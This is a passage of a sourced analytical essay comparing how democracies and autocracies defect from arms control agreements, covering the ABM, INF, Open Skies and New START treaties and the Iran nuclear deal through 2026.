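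Whether the treaty survived probably mattered less to China than the interceptors did. China was not a party, and if Russia had accepted Clinton's amendment, China would have faced up to 100 interceptors in Alaska with the treaty still in force. The timing also weakens the case that the withdrawal caused China's buildup. China's arsenal grew slowly for most of two decades after the withdrawal and expanded rapidly only from about 2020, when rivalry over Taiwan and American advances in conventional weapons gave it other reasons to build.

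The withdrawal clearly ended whatever chance START II still had. It probably also strengthened and accelerated Russian programs that American missile defense would have prompted in some form anyway, and it gave Putin a convenient justification for them. The evidence that it caused China's recent build-up is much weaker.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union had earlier violated the same treaty. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country might also guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defense. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing northeast across Soviet territory.

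Soviet officials insisted for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant for tracking objects in space, although they knew this was false. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted Article VI and recorded the explanations his government was giving the Americans. The real motive seems to have been practical. *What matters at Krasnoyarsk*, in The Christian Science Monitor, explained that the radar filled a gap in early-warning coverage and that a lawful site in the far northeast would have been very hard to build on and maintain. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, eventually told his American counterpart that convenience and cost had decided the location, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

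The United States stayed in the treaty and used the violation as leverage. It refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone, and in August 1988 it considered declaring a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to end the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Moscow had already stopped construction, and it offered to dismantle the radar if the Americans promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). Washington rejected the condition, and Mikhail Gorbachev dropped it in September 1989. Shevardnadze publicly admitted "a clear violation" that October, and by May 1990 workers were taking the radar down (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*).

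The two cases fit the common view of how autocracies and democracies defect. The Soviet government lied about a violation that its own staff had acknowledged in writing, and no parliament or newspaper forced the truth out until Gorbachev loosened controls. The American government announced that it would withdraw, explained why and waited six months.

Yet the Soviet violation was easier to repair than the American withdrawal. The Americans found the 30-story radar before it operated, and they had something the Soviets wanted in exchange for its removal. Russia had no comparable remedy in 2001, because the United States was within its rights to withdraw. Soviet negotiators seem to have foreseen the danger of a lawful withdrawal, since they were willing to give up the radar for a promise that the United States would stay in the treaty for a decade.

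The comparison makes verification look more effective than it is, since a radar that large is about the easiest violation to photograph. The Soviet Union might have concealed a smaller one for much longer. The lie also did harm, because American opponents of arms control cited Krasnoyarsk for years as proof that Moscow could not be trusted.

### Golden Dome and the withdrawal today

Bush had told Russia that his missile defense was aimed at terrorists and rogue states, and for two decades American policy was to rely on deterrence, not interceptors, against Russia and China. The end of the treaty left later presidents free to change that policy, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. It is to include interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden the United States even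 to test.

The program is still far from that goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would focus on rogue states and surprise attacks against American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology. He put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, however, estimated that a system covering everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Flight tests for the space-based interceptors are to begin in 2027.

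Russia and China have attacked Golden Dome with much the same reasoning that the superpowers accepted in 1972. In a joint statement in May 2025, they accused the United States of rejecting the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms (Liang, *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, 2025). They feared that the United States could strike their nuclear forces first and then use Golden Dome to stop the few missiles that survived. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin criticized the project again in Beijing in May 2026, and blamed Washington for failing to replace New START, which had expired that February (The Standard, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*, 2026).

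China's government linked the ABM Treaty withdrawal to Golden Dome in November 2025, in its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) complains that "a certain country" withdrew from the ABM Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and built global missile defenses, which "severely undermined strategic mutual trust". It condemns Golden Dome a few lines later. The United States did withdraw from both treaties, but the complaint is self-serving. China never accepted the ABM Treaty's limits itself, and CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* notes that the orbital weapon China has tested could violate the Outer Space Treaty if China ever used it.

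Putin went further on 1 October 2026, when he told a conference that the United States, not Russia, had left the agreements that restrained the arms race (Lenta.ru, *Путин о гонке вооружений*, 2026). He did not mention that Russia had abandoned START II and revoked its ratification of the test ban. The INF Treaty is an even more awkward example for him, because the United States left it after accusing Russia of secretly breaking it.

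## The INF Treaty: a covert violation and an open exit

Russia secretly violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the United States then openly withdrew from it. The case shows both kinds of defection in one agreement, and how hard it can be to say which party ended a treaty.

### A permanent ban with temporary inspections

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit most of NATO's European members but not the United States. European leaders doubted that an American president would risk a Soviet attack on American cities to retaliate for one on Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station comparable American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. The missiles began arriving in late 1983, and four years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

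The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Ships and aircraft could still carry missiles of the same range. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Earlier treaties had relied almost entirely on satellites for verification. The INF Treaty also let each side inspect the other's listed missile bases at short notice, 20 times a year at first and ten by the end, and keep monitors outside one missile plant in the other country. But the treaty text, reprinted as the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, granted these rights for only 13 years. Inspections ended in 2001, although the ban itself had no end date.

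Continuing the inspections for longer might not have exposed the later violation. Inspectors could not enter missile factories. They permanently monitored the gates of one Soviet plant, but it assembled ballistic missiles, and the weapon that broke the treaty was a cruise missile. Regular visits to bases would still have made deploying that missile riskier.

### How Russia hid the 9M729

Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account in November 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia probably began developing a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729 by the mid-2000s, and that it disguised its tests by using an exception in the treaty. A party could test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew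 the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which looked like a lawful test of a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher, which looked like a lawful test of a short-range one. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned.

American intelligence noticed the tests in 2008 but took years to establish that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect the Senate's December 2010 vote on New START, a treaty on long-range weapons. The Congressional Research Service thought slow intelligence work could explain the delay, and a violation spread over two kinds of test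 would have been hard to recognize.

Russia denied the accusation and complained that the United States would not show its evidence. The two governments met in 2016 and 2017 in the treaty's Special Verification Commission, a forum for compliance disputes that had not met since 2000, but did not resolve the dispute. Russia began deploying the missile in December 2016. After the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017, Russia admitted that it existed but said that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometers. This did not show that the missile complied, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel.

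Russia also accused the United States of three violations, involving target rockets used in missile-defense tests, armed drones, and Mk-41 launchers at a missile-defense site in Romania. The first two charges were weak, since the targets carried no warheads and a drone returns to base instead of destroying itself. The third was stronger, because American warships fire long-range Tomahawk cruise missiles from Mk-41 launchers, and Russia could not check the American assurance that the Romanian version lacked the necessary equipment and software. The treaty covered only launchers of ground-launched missiles, so the site was probably lawful. But 16 days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a cruise missile from a Mk-41 on land in California, which at least showed that the launcher could be adapted.

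The case against Russia still rests largely on secret intelligence, though NATO's members, who saw some of it, endorsed the finding in December 2018. Later evidence supports the finding. The Star (2025), in *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, reported a Ukrainian military source's claim that a 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 kilometers in October 2025, and The Moscow Times (2025) reported that photographs showed debris marked with the missile's name. This would not prove a breach before 2019, since Russia could have improved the missile afterward, but it makes Russia's denials much harder to believe.

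### Why Russia cheated when it could have left

The INF Treaty had the same withdrawal clause as the ABM Treaty, and Russia had openly considered using it. According to Brookings, Russian media reported in 2005 that the defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, had asked his American counterpart how he would view a Russian withdrawal. Ivanov complained that Russia's neighbors could build missiles that Russia could not. In 2007 Putin proposed extending the treaty's missile ban to all countries. The United States supported the proposal, but no other country joined.

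Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while quietly building its own force. Russia also avoided the blame for ending a treaty popular in Europe, and the United States gave notice first.

### The American exit

The Trump administration at first continued Obama's policy. After a review in 2017, it reaffirmed its support for the treaty and imposed economic measures on companies involved in the 9M729. It also began research on a similar American missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody built or tested one. It promised to end both the economic measures and the research if Russia complied. On 20 October 2018, on the sidelines of a campaign rally, Trump said he would "terminate" the treaty.

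In December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In Geneva in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile if the United States demonstrated the launchers in Romania. The Americans refused because seeing the missile would not show how far it could fly, and they insisted that Russia destroy it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019), neither side had seriously tried to save the treaty after Trump's announcement. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August.

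### Russia's missile or China's

*U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* (Bugos, 2019) quotes Pompeo's formal announcement, which cited only the Russian violation as jeopardizing American supreme interests. But Trump had also complained in October 2018 that China was not a party to the treaty. American commanders had been making the same complaint for some time. Admiral Harry Harris, who led American forces in the Pacific, said in 2017 that 90% of China's missiles fell within the banned range, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On the day the treaty ended, the new defense secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted missiles of that range for the Pacific as well as Europe.

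The United States was probably willing to leave because of China. The Obama administration had known of the same Russian violation and stayed in the treaty, and Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, said the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. Leaving would free Russia to deploy the missile openly. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, told Congress that Russia might see an American exit as a reward, and that Russia alone should bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. If Russia had been the only concern, the United States could have responded with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty permitted.

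Yet the Russian breach was more than a pretext, because it made leaving politically possible. Before it came to light, the United States had tolerated Chinese missiles for years without leaving, and in 2007 it had joined Russia in urging other countries to accept the ban. NATO would probably not have supported the exit without a proven violation. Rivalry with China made leaving attractive, but the United States was slow to use its new freedom in Asia. It first sent a ground-based launcher for missiles of this range there in April 2024, when the Army took one to the Philippines for an exercise.

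### The view from Beijing

China had gained from a treaty that restrained both of its main military rivals. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Missile Program and Potential U.S. Withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) noted that China consistently refused to join the treaty but opposed the American withdrawal, which implied that China knew how much it benefited. When the treaty ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of ignoring its commitments in order to "unilaterally seek military and strategic edge".

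Chinese strategists did fear American missiles in Japan or South Korea, which could threaten China's small nuclear arsenal even with conventional warheads, as Zhao (2018) explained in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*. He also reported a common view in Beijing that great powers only pretend to support arms control, and that both Russia and the United States had long been secretly preparing a way out of the treaty. This view is unfair to the United States, which had announced its missile research and kept it within the treaty's limits. But someone who holds it would find an open exit no more reassuring than a covert violation, because both would look like the result of a plan made years earlier.

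### Open Skies and the 2020 election

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave on the Baltic, and kept them away from part of the Georgian border. In September 2019 it refused a flight over a military exercise. Unlike covert violations, these restrictions were known to the crews they affected.

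The Trump administration cited them when it gave six months' notice on 22 May 2020. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November, 19 days after Trump lost the election to Joe Biden. A notice given after 20 July would have expired under Biden, who could have revoked it. Congress had passed a law requiring the administration to inform Congress at least 120 days before giving notice, but the administration treated the requirement as unconstitutional and ignored it. If it had informed Congress in late May and then waited the 120 days, the withdrawal could not have taken effect until about March 2021.

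Biden had criticized the outgoing president's withdrawal, but rejoining was much harder than revoking a notice of withdrawal would have been. The other members, including Russia, would have had to readmit the United States, and the Senate might have had to approve the treaty again. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave too, complaining that the remaining members would not promise to keep their photographs from Washington. In May Biden's administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin, blaming Russia's continued violations. Russia's exit took effect that December.

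### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two presidents could extend it once, for up to five years, without another Senate vote. Russia was willing to extend it, but the Trump administration wanted China in the negotiations and delayed, so the treaty was two weeks from expiry when Biden took office. He and Putin extended it for the full five years on 3 February, saving an agreement that might have lapsed without the change of government.

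Russia, an autocracy, then partly left New START in the open, without giving notice of withdrawal. Both countries had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukrainian attacks on bases for Russian strategic bombers. He promised to respect the limits on weapons, but Russia stopped providing the data the United States used to check this. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, so the United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data.

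In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump turned him down and let it lapse on 5 February 2026 without trying to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China.

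### Trying to bring in China

The United States has made this demand repeatedly, with little success. When China declined to attend talks between the United States and Russia in Vienna in June 2020, Trump's envoy posted a photograph of Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. The Biden administration met Chinese officials to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China refused a second meeting, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

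China's standing objection is that its arsenal is much smaller than the American stockpile, with roughly 600 warheads in 2025 against about 3,700. In February 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, as quoted in The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*. This is a fair objection to equal cuts but a weaker one to limits on growth, which would affect China most because its arsenal is growing fastest.

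On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limiting arsenals in their joint statement, but noted that Xi had not repeated China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. That may be a small opening or just an omission. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to Lenta.ru.

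### Who defected?

When Bush left the ABM Treaty, he cited threats from other countries and did not accuse Russia of any wrongdoing. In the three later cases, each government that withdrew or suspended participation blamed its partner's conduct, so a simple count of exits is misleading.

| Treaty | Earlier conduct in dispute | How it ended | Who formally withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Russia secretly tested and deployed a banned missile | The American withdrawal ended it in August 2019 | United States |
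| Open Skies | Russia openly restricted some flights | It remains in force among the other members | United States in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| New START | Russia refused inspections, then suspended participation | It expired in February 2026 | Neither |

Russia is the main offender in all three cases if judged by who first departed from the terms, but the United States, the democracy, has the worse record on formal withdrawals, with two to Russia's one. Counting withdrawals is most misleading for the INF Treaty, because Russia cheated but never withdrew, while the United States left a treaty that no longer restrained Russia.

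Counts of which side breached a treaty first can be unreliable, because a government that wants to leave has a motive to accuse its partner, and outsiders often cannot check a charge based on secret intelligence. It helps to check whether the accuser gave the other side a real chance to comply. The United States spent more than five years asking Russia to comply with the INF Treaty before announcing that it would leave, which is hard to explain if the violation was only an excuse. Its final demand came after Trump had announced the exit, so it is much weaker evidence of good faith.

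## The Iran nuclear deal

The United States could point to a Russian violation when it left the INF Treaty, but it left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Barack Obama had made the deal, Donald Trump had campaigned against it, and 47 senators had told Iran in advance that a new president could revoke it.

### What each side gave

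Iran has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites, and from 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions because Iran would not stop enriching uranium. After nearly two years of talks, Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed on the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* in Vienna on 14 July 2015.

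Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels both reactors and bombs. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the fuel for most power reactors is 3–5%, and the uranium in bombs is about 90%. The early stages take most of the effort. According to Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Six* (2022), a country that has enriched uranium to 20% has done nearly 90% of the work needed for a bomb, and at 60% it has done 99%.

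The negotiators' main measure was breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer. The table compares the deal's limits, as Senator Manchin's office summarized them, with Iran's position before the deal and after the limits collapsed. The later figures are from Crisis Group and from Erästö, in *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on Iran's nuclear programme*.

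| | Before the deal | Limit under the deal | After the limits collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% | 3.67% for 15 years | Up to 60% from April 2021 |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg of uranium gas (about 203 kg of uranium) for 15 years | 3,674 kg of uranium in October 2022 |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching, for 10 years | 7,671 enriching in November 2021, including 2,021 advanced models |
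| Breakout time | 2–3 months | Over 12 months | Between four days and a few weeks in September 2022 |

Iran also removed the core of its Arak reactor, which could have made plutonium for bombs, and accepted closer inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The other powers eased their nuclear sanctions on 16 January 2016, after the agency certified these steps, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The main American concession was to stop punishing foreign companies that bought Iranian oil or dealt with Iranian banks.

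Iran's concessions were harder to reverse than the American ones. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the reactor core with concrete. Obama had suspended the most important American sanctions through waivers that a president had to renew every few months, so his successor could restore them by letting the waivers expire.

The Western negotiators had protected themselves against Iranian cheating with a procedure called snapback. Any participant could complain to the Security Council that another was failing to meet its commitments, and UN sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Iran had no comparable remedy if the United States left. The text recorded only that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds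 to stop meeting its own commitments.

### A deal without a Senate vote

The deal was a political commitment. In November 2015 the State Department told Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it. The department argued that the deal's success would depend on verification and the threat of renewed sanctions, whatever its legal form. Secretary of State John Kerry had been blunter in July, telling the House that the deal was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Republicans held 54 of the 100 Senate seats and opposed the deal, so it could not have won the 67 votes a treaty needed.

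Some of those Republicans had already written to Tehran. On 9 March 2015, Cotton, Hatch and colleagues told Iran's leaders, in *An Open Letter to the Leaders of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, that they would regard any deal without congressional approval as only an executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay much longer. All but seven Republican senators signed, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *GOP Letter and Responses*. Obama accused them of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran", as quoted in the Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking a deal this way would violate international law.

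The senators were closer to the truth than Zarif because the final deal was not legally binding. Iran could point to Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, but on this point the resolution mostly urged states to cooperate rather than ordering them to. The letter's signers were also among those who later pressed a president to leave the deal, so the letter was more than a neutral forecast.

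Congress did get to review the deal. A law of May 2015, which the Senate passed 98 to 1, gave it up to 60 days to examine the text before Obama could lift any sanctions that Congress had imposed. Congress could then forbid him to lift them, but he could veto that decision, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Thirty-four senators, enough to defeat a treaty, could therefore save this deal by upholding his veto. Obama never had to use it, because 42 senators blocked a final vote with a filibuster in September. A majority in each house opposed the deal, including Joe Manchin and three other Senate Democrats.

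The same law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was still justified. Obama's successor would therefore have to publicly defend the deal four times a year or disown it.

### The withdrawal

Trump certified the deal twice in 2017 and then refused in October, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given. He demanded that Congress and the European allies fix the deal. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it covered neither Iran's missiles nor its support for armed groups abroad. He also cited documents that Israeli agents had taken from an archive in Tehran, which he said proved that Iran had lied about wanting nuclear weapons.

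The documents mostly concerned work done before 2003. They were good evidence that Iran had lied about that work, but not that it was breaking the deal. The day after Trump's announcement, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. Iran had slightly exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016 and corrected this both times. In 2019, after Trump had left the deal, inspectors found uranium particles at an undeclared warehouse near Tehran. This raised serious questions about Iran's honesty, but it did not show that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment.

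The deal had no withdrawal clause, and so no notice period. The only delay was the 90 or 180 days that the U.S. Treasury gave foreign companies to wind down their business in Iran. According to Crisis Group, the Trump administration then announced more than 1,500 sanctions designations. Iran's oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day before the sanctions to about 400,000 in 2020, when the pandemic was also reducing demand.

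None of the other participants left. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but large companies, when forced to choose, chose the American market over Iran. The French oil company Total, for example, gave up a big Iranian gas project. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a clearing house called INSTEX to let European and Iranian traders settle accounts without sending money across the border. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.

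The United States controlled most of what Iran was supposed to gain from the nuclear deal, so the remaining participants could not carry on without the United States as the parties to Kyoto could, by cutting their own emissions. Having many signatories does little to protect a deal from one member's exit if that member supplies the main benefit.

### Iran's breaches

USIP noted that Iran kept to the limits for more than a year after the American exit. In May 2019 Iran announced it would reduce its compliance in stages, and in July it exceeded the caps on stockpile and enrichment. It started using advanced centrifuges that September, resumed enrichment at its underground Fordow site in November, and by January 2020 no longer recognized any limit on enrichment. It called these steps "remedial" and "reversible" and claimed the deal permitted them.

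Iran was breaking the agreement in full view of the inspectors, though autocracies have a reputation for cheating in secret. It wanted to pressure the Europeans to compensate it and the Americans to return to the deal, and a secret breach could not have done that.

Two later events, rather than the withdrawal, triggered the largest increases in enrichment. In November 2020 an attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist widely regarded as the father of Iran's nuclear program. Iran blamed Israel, and within a week its parliament passed a law ordering a rapid expansion of the program. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and restricted inspections in February. In April an explosion destroyed thousands of centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel again and began enriching to 60%.

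### The demand for a guarantee

Joe Biden wanted to rejoin the deal, and talks opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran refused to meet the Americans, so European diplomats carried messages between two hotels. Iran's lead negotiator, Abbas Araghchi, told state television that Iran would not return to the deal without a guarantee against another American exit, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Says It Needs Guarantee U.S. Won't Quit Nuclear Deal Again* (2021).

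The fullest account of this dispute is *Revealed* (2021), published in Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine that favors diplomacy with Iran. Iran at first wanted a legally binding commitment. The Americans called this understandable but said Biden could not bind the next president. In May Iran asked only for a commitment covering Biden's own term, as long as Iran complied. Western and Iranian diplomats told the magazine that the White House refused this too, citing legal obstacles. A senior American official called the account misleading. In October Biden said in a joint statement with European leaders that he was committed to staying in the deal if Iran complied, but the statement had no legal force. By then Iran had a new president, Ebrahim Raisi, whose negotiators said a promise for three or four years was no longer enough.

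The Biden administration could not give the guarantee because American law offers no way to provide it. Biden had no hope of winning the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty. In May 2022, 62 senators voted for a non-binding resolution against just one concession Iran wanted, removing its Revolutionary Guards from the American list of terrorist organizations. A treaty would not have met Iran's demand anyway, since earlier presidents had withdrawn from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties on their own authority. Congress could in theory have passed a law barring the president from restoring sanctions, but a later Congress could have repealed it. An Iranian official quoted in USIP's *Part 2* (2021) noted that Republicans in Congress were already threatening a second withdrawal.

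How long sanctions relief would last mattered a great deal to Iran. Almost at once, it could sell oil and recover frozen funds, which Brookings (2022) put in the billions of dollars. But a foreign company needs many years to earn back the money it spends on a factory, and it will not build one if it expects sanctions to return in 2025. "No one will invest in Iran", an Iranian negotiator said in Crisis Group's *Is Restoring the Iran Nuclear Deal Still Possible?* (2022). Some Iranians thought that losing the relief a second time would hurt more than never getting it. An economist cited by Crisis Group disagreed, estimating that even relief ending in 2025 would raise growth and lower inflation.

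The political risk probably mattered more than the economic one. Raisi's allies had mocked the previous government as naive for trusting the Americans, and they would have looked just as naive if the United States had withdrawn again under a new president.

The negotiators discussed several substitutes for a guarantee:

- **A longer wind-down.** Washington agreed to give foreign companies more than the usual 90 to 180 days to leave Iran if sanctions returned. One news report put the period at three years and one month. JINSA's *Iran Responds to “Final” Nuclear Deal Proposal*, from an American institute critical of the deal, doubted that anyone could enforce this. A president hostile to the deal could presumably have shortened the period.
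- **A statement by Congress.** Iran's foreign minister suggested that Western parliaments, or at least their speakers, declare their support for the deal, according to *Iran calls for US ‘political statement’ on commitment to nuclear deal*. This would not have bound anyone, and Congress was unlikely to agree to it.
- **A faster Iranian restart.** JINSA understood Iran to want terms that would let it rebuild its program quickly, so that the United States would pay a "heavy price" for leaving. This was the only idea that did not rely on an American promise. But it would have shortened breakout time, and lengthening breakout time was the reason the West wanted a deal.
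- **Staged steps.** Under the draft timetable, Iran would first freeze its most sensitive work while the United States allowed some oil exports. Iran would start dismantling equipment only later. This protected Iran for the first few months, but not after the 2024 election.

The missing guarantee does not by itself explain why the talks failed. European diplomats thought Iran's worry legitimate, and the Arms Control Association described it as central from the beginning, but by March 2022 the negotiators had a nearly complete text without a guarantee. Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, then delayed the talks by demanding that its trade with Iran be exempt from Western sanctions. After that, Iran and the United States disagreed over the Revolutionary Guards and over the IAEA's investigation of undeclared sites, which Iran wanted closed whatever the inspectors found. Western officials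 said that Iran's negotiator spent nearly three-quarters of a June meeting in Doha on the investigation. In August, according to Erästö, the Americans seemed ready to accept the EU's final draft, but Iran responded with new demands about the investigation. Iran's violent suppression of protests that autumn and its supply of drones to Russia made further talks politically very difficult in the West.

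The lack of a guarantee made the deal worth less to Iran and probably made it less willing to compromise on everything else. There were other obstacles to reviving the deal, including some that came later. By October 2024, both governments regarded it as beyond revival (Davenport, 2024, *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran for 2025*). Trump won the presidency again the next month. If Biden had revived the deal in 2022, Trump might well have left it in 2025, as the Iranians had feared.

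### Strikes, snapback and war

Trump opened his own talks with Iran in April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, apart from one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

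Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, according to the EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement*. UN sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Russia and China called the move unlawful. The United States had given up snapback, its strongest means of enforcing the deal, by leaving. When the Trump administration tried to trigger it in August 2020, nearly all the other members of the Security Council answered that the United States had lost the right to do so.

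Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement. The deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement. In early December the United States and Iran were still exchanging occasional strikes, the U.S. Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was keeping most ships out of the Strait of Hormuz.

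Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day the IAEA reported regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran is thought to keep its uranium enriched to 60%. Araghchi, who had asked for the guarantee in 2021 and is now foreign minister, said in December that Iran does not trust the United States. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he wants the United States either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take confidence-building steps before detailed talks begin.

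### The critics' case

Critics said from the start that the deal only postponed the danger. Its limits on centrifuges lasted ten years, and from the eighth year Iran could build and store much better ones. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial limits ended. Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, even if Iran complied.

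Supporters such as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the caps on enrichment and stockpile lasted 15 years. Iran's duty not to build a bomb also had no end date. Their argument grew stronger after the exit, as Iran's breakout time fell to days or weeks by 2022, several years earlier than Obama had said it might under the deal. The critics had hoped that renewed sanctions would force Iran to accept stricter terms, but the sanctions had not done so by the end of Trump's first term. Satloff (2022) argued in *Three Presidents, Three Flawed Iran Policies, and the Path Ahead* that a revived deal would leave Iran closer to a bomb than the original had. He was probably right, but largely because Iran had learned to run advanced centrifuges after the original deal broke down.

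The complaint about missiles also had merit, and Iran fired many missiles at Israel and at American bases in 2026. But Iran had refused to negotiate about missiles, so the realistic choice in 2015 was a nuclear deal or no deal. Missiles are also far less dangerous without nuclear warheads.

The critics' remaining complaint was that Obama had avoided a Senate vote. A deal that most of Congress opposed was fragile, but Senate approval had not stopped the United States from leaving arms-control treaties. Republican votes in 2015 might have protected the deal by making it awkward for a Republican president to abandon, but the legal status of a treaty would have added little.

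### What the withdrawal caused

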